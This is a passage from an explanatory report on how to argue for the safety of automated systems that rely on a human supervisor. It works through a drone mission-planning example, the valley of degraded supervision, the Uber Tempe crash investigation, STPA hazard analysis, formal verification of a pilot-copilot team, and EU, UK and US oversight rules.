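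A logged average of five minutes per plan may also include periods when the supervisor was rushed. If thirty plans arrive in the hour before the weather turns, she has two minutes for each. The operator should compare how often she missed errors in planted plans when her queue was short and when it was long. With only 31 misses split between the two groups, the operator may need another year of results to see a difference.

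The attention logs have a different weakness, since someone can open a forecast without taking it in. Some planted plans should have a fault that only the forecast reveals. If the supervisor opens the forecast and still accepts most of these plans, the log is poor evidence that she is attentive.

A written rule is similarly weak evidence that the supervisor has the authority to reject a plan, since senior people can overrule a sound objection, as they did before the drone DarkStar crashed. The drone operator could show how long missions waited after past rejections, whether anyone resubmitted a rejected plan unchanged, and whether the supervisor rejected fewer plans in busy weeks. These records don't really test her authority if she has never delayed an important customer.

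The planted errors may also not represent the errors in real plans. If the supervisor also misses 31 per cent of the real bad plans, about 25 of the plans she accepts each year are bad, and a recheck of 2,000 accepted plans should find about five of them. If all five had faults absent from the planted set, the operator would have to doubt the 40 per cent limit, however carefully it had run the test.

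The person judging the argument can make the same mistake as the supervisor. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns about safety and regulatory reviewers who routinely see an AI system's output before forming their own judgement. If the system reports no problems, they may treat this as evidence that nothing is wrong, even though there may be problems it cannot detect. Barrett's team had its members write down their concerns separately before discussing them. A reviewer of the drone argument could also write down their own concerns before reading any list of weaknesses from the operator or a language model.

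### When a better planner makes the supervisor worse

People who test self-driving cars on public roads have a job much like monitoring a plan during execution. They watch the software drive and take over when it fails. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a developer should have to show before relying on a test driver. The driver must be alert, able to respond in time, and able to deal with the failure adequately, for example without swerving into oncoming traffic. The software's failures must also be of a kind, and happen at a rate, that a person can supervise effectively.

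The last requirement is unusual because it concerns the software's effect on the driver. The rate of failures on the road depends on the software's failure rate multiplied by the driver's, much as the number of executed bad plans depends on prevalence multiplied by the miss rate. Koopman and Osyk argue that the driver's failure rate is likely to rise when the software's falls.

Koopman and Osyk describe how this might happen as the software matures. A car that tries to leave the road every few seconds should not be on a public road. If it fails every few minutes, the driver stays alert because she expects to intervene soon, although she may choose the wrong response or become tired. When failures are infrequent, she begins to lose focus, but the car still fails often enough to be dangerous. They call this the "valley of degraded supervision".

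The danger decreases again once failures are very rare, especially if the car detects most of them and warns the driver early enough. Even a fairly disengaged driver may then be adequate. If the car essentially never fails, the driver is there only in case the developer is wrong about that, and it is hard to judge how well she would perform.

The curves use hypothetical data. Along part of the more pessimistic curve, the supervised test car is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. The curves are a good reason to look for such a valley, but a developer can't use them to determine where it begins or how deep it is.

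Improving the planner increases the number of bad plans executed only if the supervisor's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of bad plans falls. Without the validator, the supervisor in the running example misses 25 per cent of 200 bad plans a year, so 50 are executed. A new planner that produced fewer than 50 bad plans a year would be safer even if she stopped checking. But a planner that produced 100 would be more dangerous than the old one if her miss rate rose above 50 per cent.

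Rarity alone may not cause such a rise. For the ideal observer described earlier, cutting the share of bad plans from 2 to 0.1 per cent raised the miss rate but still reduced the number of bad plans that went ahead. A valley would probably also require the supervisor to check less, which the experiments on complacency make plausible.

Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision should become stricter while the software is moving from immature to moderately mature, although managers may be tempted to relax it, and that the developer should revisit the safety argument as the failure rate falls. The drone operator has to cut the number of bad plans reaching the supervisor from 80 to 2.5 a year, which would change the conditions under which she was tested. Bad plans made up about 1.8 per cent of what she saw during the test, which included 100 planted errors. After the improvement, the share would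 be about 1 per cent if the planting continued. If it stopped, she would see one bad plan in 4,000, and the operator would have no good reason to rely on the test result.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, found that Uber had relied on the test driver to recognise a hazard and take control in time.

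Much of a safety argument that relied on the driver would have been true. From 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, the driver had a clear line of sight to her, and the street lighting was sufficient. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. Investigators found no evidence that the driver was tired or impaired. Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. The driver could also take control at any time.

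But she was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Uber had little evidence that its drivers were attentive. It banned phones and had installed cameras that faced the driver, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It usually checked the recordings only after somebody reported a possible violation, so it could not know how many other drivers had broken the rule.

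Until autumn 2017, two employees travelled in each car, one watching the road and the other making notes on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The NTSB points out that this removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties. It also gave her a task that required looking away from the road.

Meanwhile, engineers had made the car more dependent on her. They had disabled the manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When Uber's software detected an emergency requiring hard braking, it waited one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. If it then calculated that braking could not prevent the crash, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The software also never correctly identified the pedestrian, and it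 could not predict that someone on foot might cross the road away from a crossing.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. That record is not enough to show that the drivers were reliable, because it does not show how often they were watching the road or how often the car needed them to intervene.

The investigators described the driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. They had video of where she was looking, so their explanation avoids the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. Still, choosing to watch television is different from gradually losing concentration, which a shorter shift would do more to prevent.

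After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The cameras recorded whether drivers followed the earlier phone ban. Nation Thailand reports that the NTSB wanted federal officials to check whether developers' test plans include adequate monitoring of driver engagement.

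### A number, a bound or neither

An engineer could use the test's best estimate of the drone supervisor's miss rate, 31 per cent, to predict that about 25 bad plans will be executed a year. The estimate is useful for comparing two screens or two ways of organising the work. In a safety argument, though, a reader may overlook that the estimate comes from 100 planted errors.

An upper limit of 40 per cent on the miss rate allows for the size of the sample and gives 32 executed bad plans, but it does not allow for a test that was easier than the job. If the operator has no relevant test, the only safe upper limit is 100 per cent, so the safety argument can give the supervisor no credit for catching errors. This applies even to a skilled supervisor, since the Tempe driver was trained, sober and rested but did not intervene in time.

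Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her students analyze safety without assigning probabilities. In their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for ways in which people and software can make an unsafe decision, then derive rules for the design. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to an operator who approves or denies automated plans for several drones.

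The analysts first listed the losses to avoid, such as a death or a damaged drone, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as drones flying too close together. They then drew the chain of control from operator to planner to aircraft and asked how each decision could be unsafe. For example, the operator could approve a plan that does not meet the mission's objectives, fail to approve one that does, or approve a good plan too late. Finally, they worked out scenarios that might lead to each unsafe decision. The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers.

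A miss rate would not include several scenarios. A plan may become urgent while it waits for approval, with no alert to the operator. The planner may update its proposal so often that she never finishes reviewing one version before the next arrives. Or she may approve a sound plan, and conditions may change before the drones carry it out, so even a supervisor who caught every bad plan could still be involved in an accident. The operator in the running example could make an approval expire when a new forecast arrives, and prevent the planner from replacing a plan while she is reading it.

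A designer who followed all 65 recommendations would still not know whether the design was safe enough, because the remaining risk could be one executed bad plan a year or fifty. People who have to choose between projects often want a ranking, and Leveson's group has tried to provide one. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis Leveson supervised, adapts the American military's risk matrix by replacing the probability of an accident with the effectiveness of a safeguard. This avoids inventing a probability, but somebody still has to judge how effective the safeguard is. When the safeguard is a human supervisor, that judgement depends largely on the errors she misses.

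The drone operator has good reason to state an upper limit in the claim, because the limit shows how far the operation is from its target. The operator also has good reason to use hazard analysis to write the claim's conditions, because the analysis covers accidents that planted errors cannot reveal.

### Proofs that assume a reliable operator

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies formal verification to a software copilot for an air taxi. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies stated requirements. When a position sensor appears unreliable, the copilot alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. If a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the copilot proposes another place to land.

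Bhattacharyya and colleagues model the pilot as well as the software. The model's "guarantees" describe what each will do, including that the pilot responds to a warning about an unreliable sensor. From these guarantees, they prove that the pilot and software together meet the team's safety requirements. They acknowledge that they cannot impose requirements on a human, and leave late or missing responses to future work.

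One proven requirement is that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the system keeps using it. This gives the pilot the final say, so if she is wrong, the aircraft will keep using a bad sensor. Such a proof can show that the software will follow a supervisor's order, but the probability that the order is right has to be estimated from other evidence.

The researchers suggest that the display could enforce some of the behaviour they assume, for example by greying out the option to abort a landing when the aircraft is not landing. Similarly, the drone operator could disable the accept button until the supervisor has opened the forecast. An engineer could then prove that the supervisor opens the forecast for every plan she accepts, but could not prove that she reads it.

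### What current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

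These duties resemble the supporting claims in the drone operator's argument, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate. A developer could describe automation bias in a manual and give the supervisor a stop button without finding out how many errors she catches. It is not yet clear whether a regulator would accept this as effective oversight.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as managing critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

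Many mission planners will fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the planner that Ernst and colleagues designed for fighter pilots. Article 14 affects drones under EU aviation law only indirectly. The Act requires the European Commission to take the article's oversight requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

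British defence policy puts more weight on the argument. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, calls for a safety case. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a 2024 directive, tells defence teams how to apply the policy's ethical principles. An engineer has to work out what kind of involvement suits the context and how reliable the person must be.

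US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to an unarmed survey drone. MIL-STD-882E has a wider scope and requires safety measures to be validated, so a reviewer has grounds to ask for evidence about a supervisor. Neither document sets a miss rate for supervisors.

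### When to reopen the argument

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state how long a safety case is valid and which changes would invalidate it. For the drone operator, a new version of the planner or validator should reopen the argument, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes. A change to the supervisor's screen or data sources, extra duties during review, a higher limit on plans per shift, or a new supervisor should also reopen it. All of these changes alter conditions in the original claim.

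Other changes are not deliberate. A stormy season may bring more hard plans, the supervisor's override rate may drift down, or an independent recheck may find a kind of fault that was not in the test. Any accident or near miss that followed the approval of a bad plan should also prompt a review, as should the release of a rejected plan.

The operator can use planted errors to set a numerical trigger, such as 15 misses in a quarter. With 25 error-seeded plans a quarter and a true miss rate of 40 per cent, the supervisor would miss 15 or more in only about 3 per cent of quarters. If her miss rate rose to 60 per cent, she would miss that many in about 59 per cent of quarters, so the operator would have an 83 per cent chance of noticing within six months. A smaller rise would take longer to detect, which is a reason to give the argument an expiry date as well.

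The operator should decide in advance what to do while the safety argument is unresolved. If the supervisor's old miss rate no longer applies, the cautious course is to assume she catches no bad plans until a new test is complete. In the running example, the operator would then assume that all 80 bad plans that pass the validator are executed, and would have to ground the drones or restrict them to missions on which a bad plan could do little harm.
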